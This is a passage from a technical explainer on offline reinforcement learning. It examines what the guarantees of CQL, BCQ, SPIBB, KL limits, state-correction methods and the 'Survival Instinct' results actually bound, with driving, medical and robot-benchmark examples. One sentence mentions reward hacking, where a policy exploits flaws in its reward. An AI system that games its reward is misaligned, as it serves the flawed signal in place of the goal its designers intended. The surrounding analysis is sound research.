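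This method has the advantage that it can permit an unlogged action, which an exact support limit never does. If every model predicts the same result from slowing slightly earlier than the recorded drivers did, the penalty is small and the policy can do so. But models that learned from the same log can share the same mistake. If no recorded car met oncoming traffic, they might all predict a smooth drive in the opposite lane, and the policy would receive no penalty for going there. Agreement between the models is evidence of safety only if their errors are independent enough to show up as disagreement.

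### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The older losses remain in use, often as parts of newer systems. Guillen-Perez trained the driving policy with CQL in 2025, and the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline. IQL is especially common as a component. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Skills* (2025) describes IQL with advantage-weighted regression as the policy step. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the same combination and mentions a TD3+BC-style loss as an alternative.

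The policy network has changed more than the losses. A *diffusion* policy produces an action by removing random noise in steps. A *flow* policy moves the noise to an action along a learned velocity field. Both can represent separate groups of actions, such as steering left or right of the branch, without filling the gap between them. Dong and colleagues explain that a single bell curve fitted to several groups gives a poor estimate of divergence, so a regularized method may reject actions in the log or drift toward actions outside it. They use diffusion models for both the behavior policy and the new policy, and they correct the critic by pulling its estimates toward the value of the behavior policy, which can raise or lower them.

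Pang and colleagues use a flow policy with no explicit penalty. They label each logged action 1 if its advantage is zero or more and 0 otherwise, train the policy to imitate the log given the label, and then always condition it on label 1. They prove that this would reproduce the KL-regularized solution exactly if the probability of label 1 were proportional to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, but the 0/1 labels are cruder. In the four-action example, with the log's average value of 1.08 as the baseline, B and C get label 1. A policy that imitated those entries exactly would choose B 96.7% of the time and C 3.3%, and would still never choose D. Their method also strengthens the effect of the label during training, so the actual shares would differ.

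Even flexible policies learn the support from examples and reproduce it imperfectly. In the tests by Fukazawa and colleagues, about 1% of a diffusion policy's actions were out-of-distribution. At that rate, a controller that acts ten times per second would take about one such action every ten seconds.

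## What do the guarantees actually guarantee?

Most of these methods come with theorems, some with "safe" in their names. Each theorem bounds a particular quantity, usually expected reward, under particular assumptions. Its implications for harm depend on whether that quantity accounts for harm and whether the assumptions hold in a real setting, such as a road or hospital ward.

### Exact values in a deterministic world

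Fujimoto and colleagues prove their results for a simplified version of BCQ. It stores values in a table with one entry per state-action pair, and its Bellman target takes the maximum over logged actions only:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in D} Q(s',a').$$

The main theorem has two conditions. The problem must be *deterministic*, so that the same action in the same state has the same result. The log must be *coherent*, which means that each logged step either ends the run or leads to a state where another logged step starts. A log of complete runs is always coherent. If training samples every entry often enough, the method converges to the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs. From any state in the log, this policy earns at least as much reward as the behavior policy.

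A second theorem shows that, in a deterministic problem, the log determines a policy's exact value for every possible reward function if and only if the policy uses only logged state-action pairs. One example of each pair is enough, because repeating the action in the same state would give the same result.

Every step that such a policy takes is already in the log with the same outcome, so if no logged step hurt anyone, no step the policy takes will either. This is close to a safety guarantee that requires no labels.

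But the theorem restricts only which steps the policy takes, not how often it takes them. If the recorded drivers tailgated 1% of the time and tailgating earns more reward, the new policy may tailgate constantly. The policy can also join steps from different runs into a sequence that nobody tried. For example, each dose of a drug may be harmless by itself, but a long series of doses may not be, and the policy can't account for this if the state leaves out the total dose so far.

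The bigger problem is that the outcomes of driving and medical treatment aren't deterministic. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that exact evaluation may then take infinitely many samples, because the frequencies in the log have to match the true probabilities. Rare harms are the hardest to estimate. If overtaking on a certain bend causes a crash once in 1,000 times, a log with 1,000 such maneuvers has a 37% chance of containing no crash. Ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 maneuvers without a crash.

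### Lower bounds on value

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's value estimates are too low rather than too high, in two different senses. The stronger result, their Theorem 3.1, applies to a version of CQL that lowers the values of actions drawn from some distribution $\mu$ and never raises the values of logged actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimates satisfy

$$\hat Q(s,a) \le Q(s,a) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \frac{\mu(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t,a_t)}}\Big],$$

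where $C$ is a constant that depends on $\delta$ and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The middle term is the penalty and the last one is sampling error. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the error, and every single estimate is at or below the true value. This is a *pointwise* bound.

The version of CQL in common use also raises the values of logged actions. For this version, Theorem 3.2 bounds only the average estimate over the actions the policy takes, $\hat V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s,a)]$. It assumes that $\mu$ equals the policy $\pi$. The penalty at each step is then $\alpha$ times

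$$D_{\mathrm{CQL}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

The four-action example shows the difference. Suppose the Bellman targets of 1, 1.2 and 3 for A, B and C are the true values. At $\alpha = 1$, CQL's estimates were 1.20, 0.85 and −1.17. A policy that takes each action in proportion to $\exp\hat Q$ chooses A 56% of the time, B 39% and C 5%. Its average value is 0.94 under the estimates and 1.18 under the true values, so the average bound holds, but the pointwise bound fails because the estimate for A is 0.2 too high.

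Kumar and colleagues prefer the average bound because it causes less needless pessimism. It allows the critic to overestimate a particular action if it underestimates others by enough. In this formula, the critic overestimates actions that the learned policy takes less often than the behavior policy did, so they are at least actions that the behavior policy sometimes took.

The assumptions matter more for safety. To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action appears in the log for every logged state, which excludes the unlogged actions that an implicit safety mechanism is supposed to prevent. The basic proof also assumes that the critic can represent every value exactly, although they extend it to linear models and an idealized kind of neural network. Their implementation fixes $\alpha$ or tunes it automatically instead of calculating it from the theorem. They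 compared estimated and actual returns on three tasks. CQL's estimates were below the actual returns on all three, while BEAR and ensembles of critics tended to overestimate.

In all these results, "value" means reward. If a delivery robot earns reward for distance covered, a lower bound on its value guarantees a minimum distance. The robot could satisfy that bound and still hit a pedestrian.

Kumar and colleagues also prove what they call a $\zeta$-safe policy improvement. With high probability,

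$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_\beta) - \zeta.$$

The margin $\zeta$ is a sampling-error term minus the improvement predicted from the log. The sampling error grows as the policy moves away from the logged behavior and shrinks as the log gets larger.

Putting harm into the reward helps less than one might expect. Suppose each collision costs 100 points. Write $J = R - 100k$, where $R$ is all other reward and $k$ is the expected discounted number of collisions. The inequality then becomes

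$$k_{\pi} \le k_{\beta} + \frac{R_{\pi} - R_{\beta} + \zeta}{100}.$$

Even with $\zeta = 0$, a policy that gains 10 points from faster driving may cause 0.1 more collisions per run and still count as a safe improvement. Bounding harm separately requires data with harm labeled. With a labeled cost signal, *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves separate inequalities for reward and cost, so neither can be much worse than under the behavior policy.

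### Not much worse than the baseline

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposes SPIBB, an algorithm that copies the behavior policy, called the baseline in this literature, where data are sparse. SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If a pair occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions, according to a model of the environment estimated from the log.

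In the four-action state with $N_\wedge = 5$, the log after 100 visits has 70 examples of A, 29 of B, one of C and none of D. SPIBB leaves C at 1% and D at 0%, and gives the other 99% to B. After 1,000 visits, C has ten examples, so SPIBB can change its probability and chooses C every time.

SPIBB treats rare actions differently from the other methods. If C is the emergency maneuver onto the verge, CQL may suppress it, while SPIBB keeps it at the baseline's rate until the log has enough examples to judge it. SPIBB preserves the baseline's rare mistakes in the same way.

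The theorem by Laroche and colleagues assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a known baseline that produced the log. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4\sqrt{2}\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N_\wedge}} - \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_\beta)\big), \qquad L = |S|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}.$$

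Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the return, and $\hat J$ is the return in the estimated model.

Laroche and colleagues call safety an "overloaded term" in reinforcement learning and use it to mean protection against errors in the estimated model. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and guarantees only that the new policy approximately improves on it. To get a guarantee about harm, they add a list of unsafe states and remove actions whose worst-case chance of leading to one is too high.

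The probability $1-\delta$ covers only the randomness in collecting the log. The guaranteed return is an average over everything that may happen after deployment, so a policy that does well on most days but causes a disaster on one day in a thousand can satisfy the theorem whichever log is collected.

SPIBB's experiments measure the same kind of safety. Laroche and colleagues used a 25-square grid where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. They generated 100,000 random logs, trained a policy on each, and averaged the results of the worst 1%. Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst policies were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome made those actions look good. SPIBB avoided nearly all of these failures. A relaxed variant, which may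 lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, did even better, although Laroche and colleagues have no improvement theorem for it.

### How much data the SPIBB bound needs

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated what the theorem requires in a small problem called Wet Chicken, where a boater tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The problem has 25 positions and five actions, and all returns lie between 0 and 80. The baseline scored 29.5, and they asked for a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the new policy would score no more than 8 points below the baseline.

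The theorem then requires $N_\wedge$ to be 1,832,114. SPIBB would return the baseline unless the log had far more than ten million entries. Even the guaranteed score of 21.5 would be a weak assurance, since paddling at random scores 20.7.

In the performance tests, the best threshold for SPIBB on this problem was 7. At that value, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 4,100 points, which guarantees nothing because returns can't differ by more than 80. SPIBB's good results at such thresholds are experimental, and the theorem doesn't explain them.

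Later work has reduced the number of samples the guarantee requires. The formula includes the term $|S|\ln 2$ because an action might lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) leaves SPIBB itself unchanged but mathematically breaks each transition into a series of two-way choices. The number of samples needed per state-action pair then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, instead of roughly in proportion to the number of states.

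The baseline's exact probabilities are often unknown, for example when the log records the decisions of many doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) proves that SPIBB can use the action frequencies in the log instead. This adds a second error term to $\zeta$ that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded runs.

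One published guarantee in this family turned out to be wrong. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) allows small changes to the baseline policy even for rare state-action pairs, with a tighter limit where there are fewer data. Its main proof assumes that the uncertainty about the next step is never much greater than the uncertainty about the current one. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to $n$ different states with equal probability. Each of those states gets about $1/n$ of the visits, so its uncertainty is about $\sqrt n$ times as large. For discount factors above about 0.71, two successor states are enough to break the assumption.

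Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a constraint to the algorithm. With a million logged steps, the repaired version averaged 32.1 points in the worst 1% of runs, or 35.4 with a sharper error estimate. The guaranteed minimum was still 21.5. An older method, which subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation, averaged 38.0 in the worst 1% of runs and had a much tighter guarantee of 37.6. But that guarantee assumes value estimates follow a bell curve and ignores correlations between them. Among the SPIBB-type algorithms, another variant, which has no proof, performed best overall.

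### What a KL limit says about a bad event

A limit on KL divergence differs from these results because it restricts the probability of every event, whether or not anyone has labeled it. Let $E$ be any set of harmful actions in one state. Suppose the behavior policy chooses from $E$ with probability $p$ and the new policy does so with probability $q$. Sorting the actions into two groups, harmful and other, discards information, and discarding information can't increase the KL divergence. If the divergence between the full policies is at most $D$, it follows that

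$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D.$$

Solving for the largest $q$ gives these limits:

| Divergence $D$ (nats) | Limit if $p$ is 1 in 1,000 | Limit if $p$ is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 17.9% |

A divergence of 0.5 nats therefore allows the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to rise by a factor of up to 127, to 12.7%. If the event is a thousand times rarer in the log, its probability can still rise to 5.1%. To guarantee that a one-in-a-thousand event at most doubles in probability, the divergence must stay below about 0.0004 nats.

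A KL-regularized policy can reach these limits. At 0.5 nats, it does so if the critic's value estimates for the harmful actions are about $5\lambda$ above those for all the others, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per nat. If the estimates for the harmful actions are below those for the others, the policy takes these actions less often than they appear in the log. The divergence therefore limits how much damage a bad value estimate can do, but whether that damage occurs depends on the estimate.

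If an event has probability $p = 0$, any finite divergence forces $q$ to be zero too, because a positive $q$ would make the left side infinite. This is the clearest sense in which staying close to the logged data guarantees safety. But as action D showed, the guarantee holds only for the exact behavior policy. With a fitted model, the limits in the table may apply instead.

The calculation also applies to a single state, while most training objectives limit only an average over logged states. An average of 0.005 nats could mean 0.5 nats in one state out of a hundred and zero in the rest, which makes the average misleading if that one state is the dangerous one.

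CQL's divergence limits rare events more tightly. A standard inequality gives $q \le p + \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{CQL}}\,p(1-p)}$, so when the divergence is 0.5, a one-in-a-thousand event can rise to 2.3% and a one-in-a-million event to 0.07%. The two divergences aren't on the same scale, but the CQL limit falls much faster as the event gets rarer. However, CQL only penalizes this divergence and doesn't cap it.

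### From a single step to a whole run

Small risks at each step add up. If a policy has a 0.001 chance per step of leaving the data, its chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Keeping the total risk over those steps at 1% would require a per-step risk of about one in 100,000.

Divergence also accumulates across steps, because the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole runs equals the expected sum of the per-step divergences in the states the new policy visits. If a crash happens in one run out of 1,000 under the behavior policy, the inequality allows the new policy to crash every time once the total divergence exceeds $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. At 0.5 nats per step, this takes 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds of driving. Keeping the limit on crash probability at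 12.7% over 1,000 steps would require an average divergence of 0.0005 nats per step.

A strict support constraint does extend to whole runs, in a limited sense. If the new policy never takes an action that the behavior policy couldn't take, the behavior policy could have produced every run that the new policy produces. But some of those runs may be extremely unlikely under the behavior policy. Suppose that at each of ten steps in a row, the new policy takes an action that the behavior policy takes 1% of the time. Every action is in the support, but the behavior policy would take all ten with a probability of only $10^{-20}$, so the log almost certainly contains no example of where that sequence leads.

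A policy can therefore reach unfamiliar states even when all its actions are familiar. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that although training the critic never requires a value for an unlogged state, the policy "may suffer from state distribution shift at test time". Proofs that a policy stays within the support in the long run need further assumptions.

*Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) describes several ways a policy can end up in a state outside the log. The policy may take an unlogged action, or it may start in an unlogged state when deployed. Chance can also lead to an unlogged state after a logged action. The environment may also change, for instance through a disturbance that was absent when the data were collected. A constraint on actions addresses only the first of these causes. Once the policy is in an unfamiliar state, there are no logged actions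 for it to stay close to.

### Steering back to familiar states

Some methods therefore regularize the states that a policy visits. Researchers have also applied this idea to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar states, whereas CQL lowers the values of actions. Its theorem has the same form as CQL's. With high probability, the learned policy's expected return is at most $\zeta$ below that of the behavior policy, but the theorem does not bound cost.

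Other methods train the policy to return to the data after leaving it. An early one, SDC (2022), makes the distribution of next states match the behavior policy's. Its successors OSR (2023) and SCAS (2024) use learned models of the environment to choose actions that lead back to logged states. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, AAAI 2026) introduced Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), which rewards the policy for reaching any state that is common enough in the log, so it doesn't have to return to one particular state.

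DASP first trains a model with two encoders and a decoder. One encoder turns a state and action into a short code, and the other does the same for the state that followed. Training makes the two codes agree, so the model can predict the next state and estimate how common such states are in the log. The policy's training then has three steps:

1. Add random noise to a logged state $s$ to imitate an unfamiliar state $\hat s$.
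2. Let the policy choose an action in $\hat s$, and predict where it leads.
3. Reward the policy according to how common the predicted state is, up to a cap.

The policy maximizes this bonus $R$ together with the usual value:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}[R(\hat s,a)].$$

The cap matters because a policy that only seeks familiar states may do nothing useful. In the grid experiment by Laroche and colleagues, one very pessimistic method learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of going to the goal.

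On 15 standard tasks with simulated robots, DASP averaged 89.0 points, compared with 86.2 for OSR and 67.4 for CQL. A more relevant test for safety applied simulated forces that pushed the robots into states outside the log. Here are the scores with the largest force, and in brackets the percentage drop from each method's normal score:

| Robot | DASP | OSR | SDC | RORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 54.6 (22%) | 50.8 (24%) | 34.0 (28%) | 35.4 (47%) |
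| Hopper | 89.5 (18%) | 94.7 (10%) | 75.5 (17%) | 82.1 (22%) |
| Walker2d | 89.1 (18%) | 88.6 (13%) | 65.3 (19%) | 71.8 (30%) |

RORL smooths its estimates to withstand small disturbances and doesn't train the policy to return. The methods that do train it lost a smaller share of their scores in every case, which suggests that recovery can be learned from a fixed log. DASP's advantage over OSR is less clear. It had higher scores on two robots, but it lost a larger share of its normal score on two. (Jiang and colleagues list smaller drops for DASP, of 14% to 21%, but these don't match their own scores.)

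None of this measures harm. Jiang and colleagues call a state safe if it is common in the log. To check their safety score, they labeled a well-trained policy's actions safe and random actions unsafe, then compared the two. On Halfcheetah, the safe actions averaged 0.64 and the unsafe ones 0.38, so the model does distinguish familiar outcomes from unfamiliar ones. But returning to familiar states isn't always the safe choice. If a car ends up on the verge after a near miss, stopping there may be much safer than steering straight back into the traffic lane. DASP would still favor the lane, because the most common states in the log are in the lane at normal speed.

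### The guarantees compared

| Method | Quantity bounded | Main assumptions | Left unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, table version | Return is at least the behavior policy's, using logged steps only | Deterministic problem, coherent log | How often the policy takes risky logged steps; rare chance outcomes |
| CQL without raised values | Every value estimate is at or below the truth | Large enough $\alpha$; every action logged in every logged state | Cost; behavior in unfamiliar states |
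| CQL, usual version | The average estimate over the policy's actions is at or below the truth | As above, with $\mu = \pi$ | Cost; overestimates of individual actions |
| CQL, policy improvement | Return is at most $\zeta$ below the behavior policy's | Enough data for a small $\zeta$ | Cost; harm traded for reward |
| SPIBB | Return is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's | Finite problem, known baseline, very large log | Cost; the baseline's own hazards; rare disasters |
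| KL limit | Probability of any event in one state | Exact behavior policy; limit holds in that state | Whole runs, unless the total divergence is small |
| Exact support constraint | Impossible events stay impossible, even over whole runs | Exact support; unchanged environment and starting states | Events that were merely improbable |
| Conservative state values | Return is at most $\zeta$ below the behavior policy's | Enough data for a small $\zeta$ | Cost |
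| DASP | No bound on return or harm | A reliable model of next states and their density | Harm in familiar states and on the way back to them |

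## Can pessimism produce safe behavior without safety labels?

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case that offline learning can be safe despite the limits of the guarantees above. Li, Misra and colleagues trained policies on useless or backwards rewards, and many still kept a simulated robot from falling.

Their clearest example uses Hopper, the one-legged robot. The training data come from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and were logged from a partly trained policy that fell after 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. The true reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Li and colleagues replaced this reward with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its own negative, which penalized staying upright and moving forward.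 They then trained policies with ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), whose critic fits the logged data while rating the new policy's actions as low as possible relative to the logged ones.

The policies trained on the three wrong rewards each stayed up for an average of at least 997 steps, compared with 808 for the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the negated reward kept hopping, even though an early fall would have ended the penalties.

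### How pessimism acts as a constraint

Write $\tilde r$ for the reward in the log, whether it is right or wrong. Many reward functions agree with $\tilde r$ on every logged state-action pair and differ elsewhere, and the log can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues call a method *admissible* if its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every one of these functions whose values outside the data lie between $-R$ and 1. One such function gives $-R$ to every unlogged pair. To do well under that function, a policy has to stay away from unlogged pairs for the whole run. An admissible method with a large $R$ therefore approximately solves a constrained MDP that nobody wrote down:

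$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0,$$

where $c_\mu(s,a)$ is 1 if the pair lies outside the support of the data and 0 otherwise. The "cost" here is leaving the data. Because the sum runs over all future steps, a policy must also avoid logged actions that lead to places where the log has no continuation. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*.

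They present nine methods as admissible in problems with finitely many states and actions. The list includes ATAC and several model-based methods, but not CQL or IQL.

$R$ has to outweigh anything a policy could gain by leaving the support. In a run of 1,000 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the best and worst totals differ by 2,000, so a policy might gain nearly that much by leaving once. Li and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 2,001 per step outside the support is enough. They assume, however, that any policy that can leave the support does so at least once per run on average. This assumption fails when outcomes are random. If a shortcut with higher reward leaves the support in one run out of 1,000, the expected penalty is only about 2, and the penalty may have to be 1,000 times larger to rule the shortcut out. Preventing rare harms therefore requires extreme pessimism, which in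 turn needs more data. The error bound for ATAC grows in proportion to the largest value the critic can output and shrinks only with the cube root of the number of logged steps.

### The lava and the key

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea on a five-by-five grid. The robot can step forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. A run lasts at most 20 steps. In 100 of the 500 logged runs, the robot takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the same patch of lava. Recording stops when the robot touches lava, while a robot that reaches the key can stay there until the run ends.

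A cloned policy takes the most common action in each state, so it walks into the lava and earns −1.19. PEVI, the count-based method, reaches the key and earns the optimal 0.92, whether it is given the true reward or zero, random or negated rewards.

With zero reward, a run that reached the key has logged actions all the way to step 20, so its value is 0. A run that hit the lava stops early, and the log has no actions from that point on. PEVI gives a state with no logged actions the lowest value allowed, here −1 (leaving out the count penalty, which this deterministic problem doesn't need). PEVI therefore chooses the route to the key where the two routes split. With the negated reward, the lava gives a reward of 1 and the route to the key gives −0.92, so the lowest value allowed has to be below about −2 for PEVI to choose the key.

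The log records the step into the lava 400 times. This is the most common choice at that point, so a constraint on single actions wouldn't exclude it. With zero reward, a KL penalty would leave the policy choosing actions as often as they appear in the log, and the robot would walk into the lava in 80% of runs. PEVI avoids the lava only because the recording stops there, even though the rules of the grid let the robot keep walking through it. If the recording had continued for all 20 steps, both routes would have been worth 0, and PEVI would have preferred the lava with the negated reward.

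### When staying in the data is enough

Keeping a policy within the data is useful only if the policies that can stay there are good. Li and colleagues call data *positively biased* when this holds. Their definition considers a class of possibly wrong rewards and every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem with any one of them. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if each such policy's true return falls short of the best achievable by at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that shrinks as the solution becomes more exact.

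Data from an optimal policy qualify, because a policy can stay within them only by acting optimally. Data with *length bias*, in which longer runs are better runs, also qualify. This bias arises when people cut a recording short because the robot is about to fall or is making no progress. The behavior policy can still be poor, as in the grid, where it hit the lava four times out of five.

Theorem 1 combines this bias with pessimism. Its conditions, including those in the formal version, are:

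- The logged reward, right or wrong, lies between −1 and 1.
- The data cover every state and action that the best policy would visit, and they are positively biased for the rewards in question.
- Some policy never leaves the support.
- A slight relaxation of the ban on leaving the support increases the achievable logged reward only slightly. The best policy under the ban also has a bounded ratio between its visits to any state-action pair and the log's.
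- The method is pessimistic enough, and the log is large enough.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the learned policy's true return is close to the best possible, and the policy is unlikely to visit a state outside the data. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because either a correct reward or positively biased data is enough for a good policy.

Corollary 2 gives the safety result without assuming positive bias. Suppose the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data's support. A sufficiently pessimistic method with enough data then learns a policy that visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. The people or programs that produced the data need not have been safe, since someone may have stopped them before they reached an unsafe state or removed the unsafe parts afterward.

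The theorem requires that some policy can stay within the support, which is a stricter condition than it looks. If a gust of wind can knock the robot over however it moves, and the log leaves out the falls, then every policy sometimes leaves the support and the theorem doesn't apply. Conditions on most real roads and in most hospital wards are similar.

### Robots that can fall

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, including those for tuning. Besides ATAC, they tested IQL, CQL, a relative of ATAC called PSPI, and the decision transformer (DT), which learns to predict the logged actions that go with a requested return. They used three D4RL robots: Hopper, Walker2d, and Halfcheetah. An episode ends early if Hopper or Walker2d falls, but Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps.

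The datasets differ in who produced them. "Random" data come from random actions and "medium" data from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" data come from many policies, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs. Scores run from about 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. These are ATAC's, averaged over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Logged behavior | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
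|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
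| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The effect is strongest on the first two rows, where longer runs have higher scores. In the random Hopper data, the robot fell after 22 steps on average, but ATAC with the negated reward kept it up for 959. The true-reward policy lasted only 79 steps, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls only for the wrong rewards. With the same deletion, ATAC with the true reward lasted 567 steps.

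On the medium-replay data, wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by a quarter to a half. These logs contain many ways of staying upright, some of them useless, so which one the policy learns depends on the reward. The policies were still much safer than the logged behavior. With the negated reward, Hopper stayed up for 910 steps, compared with 197 in the log. PSPI shows even more clearly that a policy can stay upright without doing the task well. On the same data and reward, it lasted all 1,000 steps in every run but scored 31, roughly what Hopper would get for standing still.

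Halfcheetah has no length bias because its runs all have the same length. On its medium and medium-replay data, ATAC with wrong rewards did about as well as cloning. On the medium-expert data it scored much worse, at 41 to 46 against 67.9 for cloning. The medium policy alone averages 40.7, so the negated reward steered ATAC to the worse half of the data without taking it outside the support. Li and colleagues conclude that a more diverse dataset can do harm when the reward is poor. This goes against the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible.

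They also propose measuring positive bias by dividing the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst return among policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If a score of 100 is the best possible, ATAC's results give about 12 for medium Hopper data, 1.9 for Hopper medium-replay and 1.7 for Halfcheetah medium-expert. The measure requires test runs scored with the true reward, so nobody can use it to check beforehand whether an unlabeled log is safe to learn from.

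### The effect depends on the method

The number of steps before a fall is the closest thing to a safety measure in these experiments. Here are the averages for medium data:

| | Hopper, zero reward | Hopper, negated | Walker2d, zero reward | Walker2d, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged behavior | 457 | 457 | 840 | 840 |
| Cloning | 541 | 541 | 895 | 895 |
| ATAC | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
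| PSPI | 898 | 908 | 998 | 973 |
| DT | 641 | 633 | 956 | 955 |
| IQL | 539 | 631 | 831 | 739 |
| CQL | 595 | 962 | 105 | 322 |

IQL with zero reward behaves almost exactly like behavior cloning on Hopper because the values settle at zero and no action has an advantage over any other. Advantage-weighted regression then gives every logged action the same weight, which makes it behavior cloning. A KL penalty on the policy works the same way. So keeping a policy close to the log does not by itself produce the survival effect, which needs a critic that assigns low values to leaving the data and passes them back to earlier steps.

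CQL lowers the values of unlogged actions, yet it failed on four of the five Walker2d datasets. With medium-expert data and zero reward, its robot fell after 56 steps, while the logged behavior lasted 913. The wrong rewards aren't the main cause. When Li and colleagues kept the true reward and deleted only the falls, CQL's score on the medium Walker2d data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, and IQL's from 78.4 to 39.3. They suspect that the critic becomes unstable without a signal that marks the end of a run. Corollary 2 calls for removing unsafe states, but doing so sharply lowered the scores of two of the most widely used methods.

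The good results also depended partly on using the true reward to choose settings. For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings per method (except DT), mostly different degrees of pessimism. They kept the setting that scored highest on the true reward in test runs, then reported results from fresh training runs. Someone without reward labels couldn't choose the setting this way, and with too little pessimism the policy would follow the wrong reward.

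### Reaching a goal with the wrong reward

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as pushing an object or inserting a peg. Each log had 10 runs from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with added noise. A successful run ended with a marker, and a failed one timed out after 500 steps. In the peg task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of tests with the true reward and 83% to 92% with the wrong ones. Cloning succeeded in 58%. With random or negated rewards, failed runs have higher logged totals because they last longer, so maximizing the total reward would have meant failing the task.

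Results were worse on other tasks. On the drawer-opening task, behavior cloning succeeded 88% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zero reward. On the peg task, IQL's success rate fell from 60% with the true reward to 11% with the negated reward.

These results depend on the marker. With it, the method treats the robot as able to stay at the goal forever, so successful runs count as the longest. Li and colleagues added the marker. In the original Meta-World, every run lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that such data have no positive bias in general.

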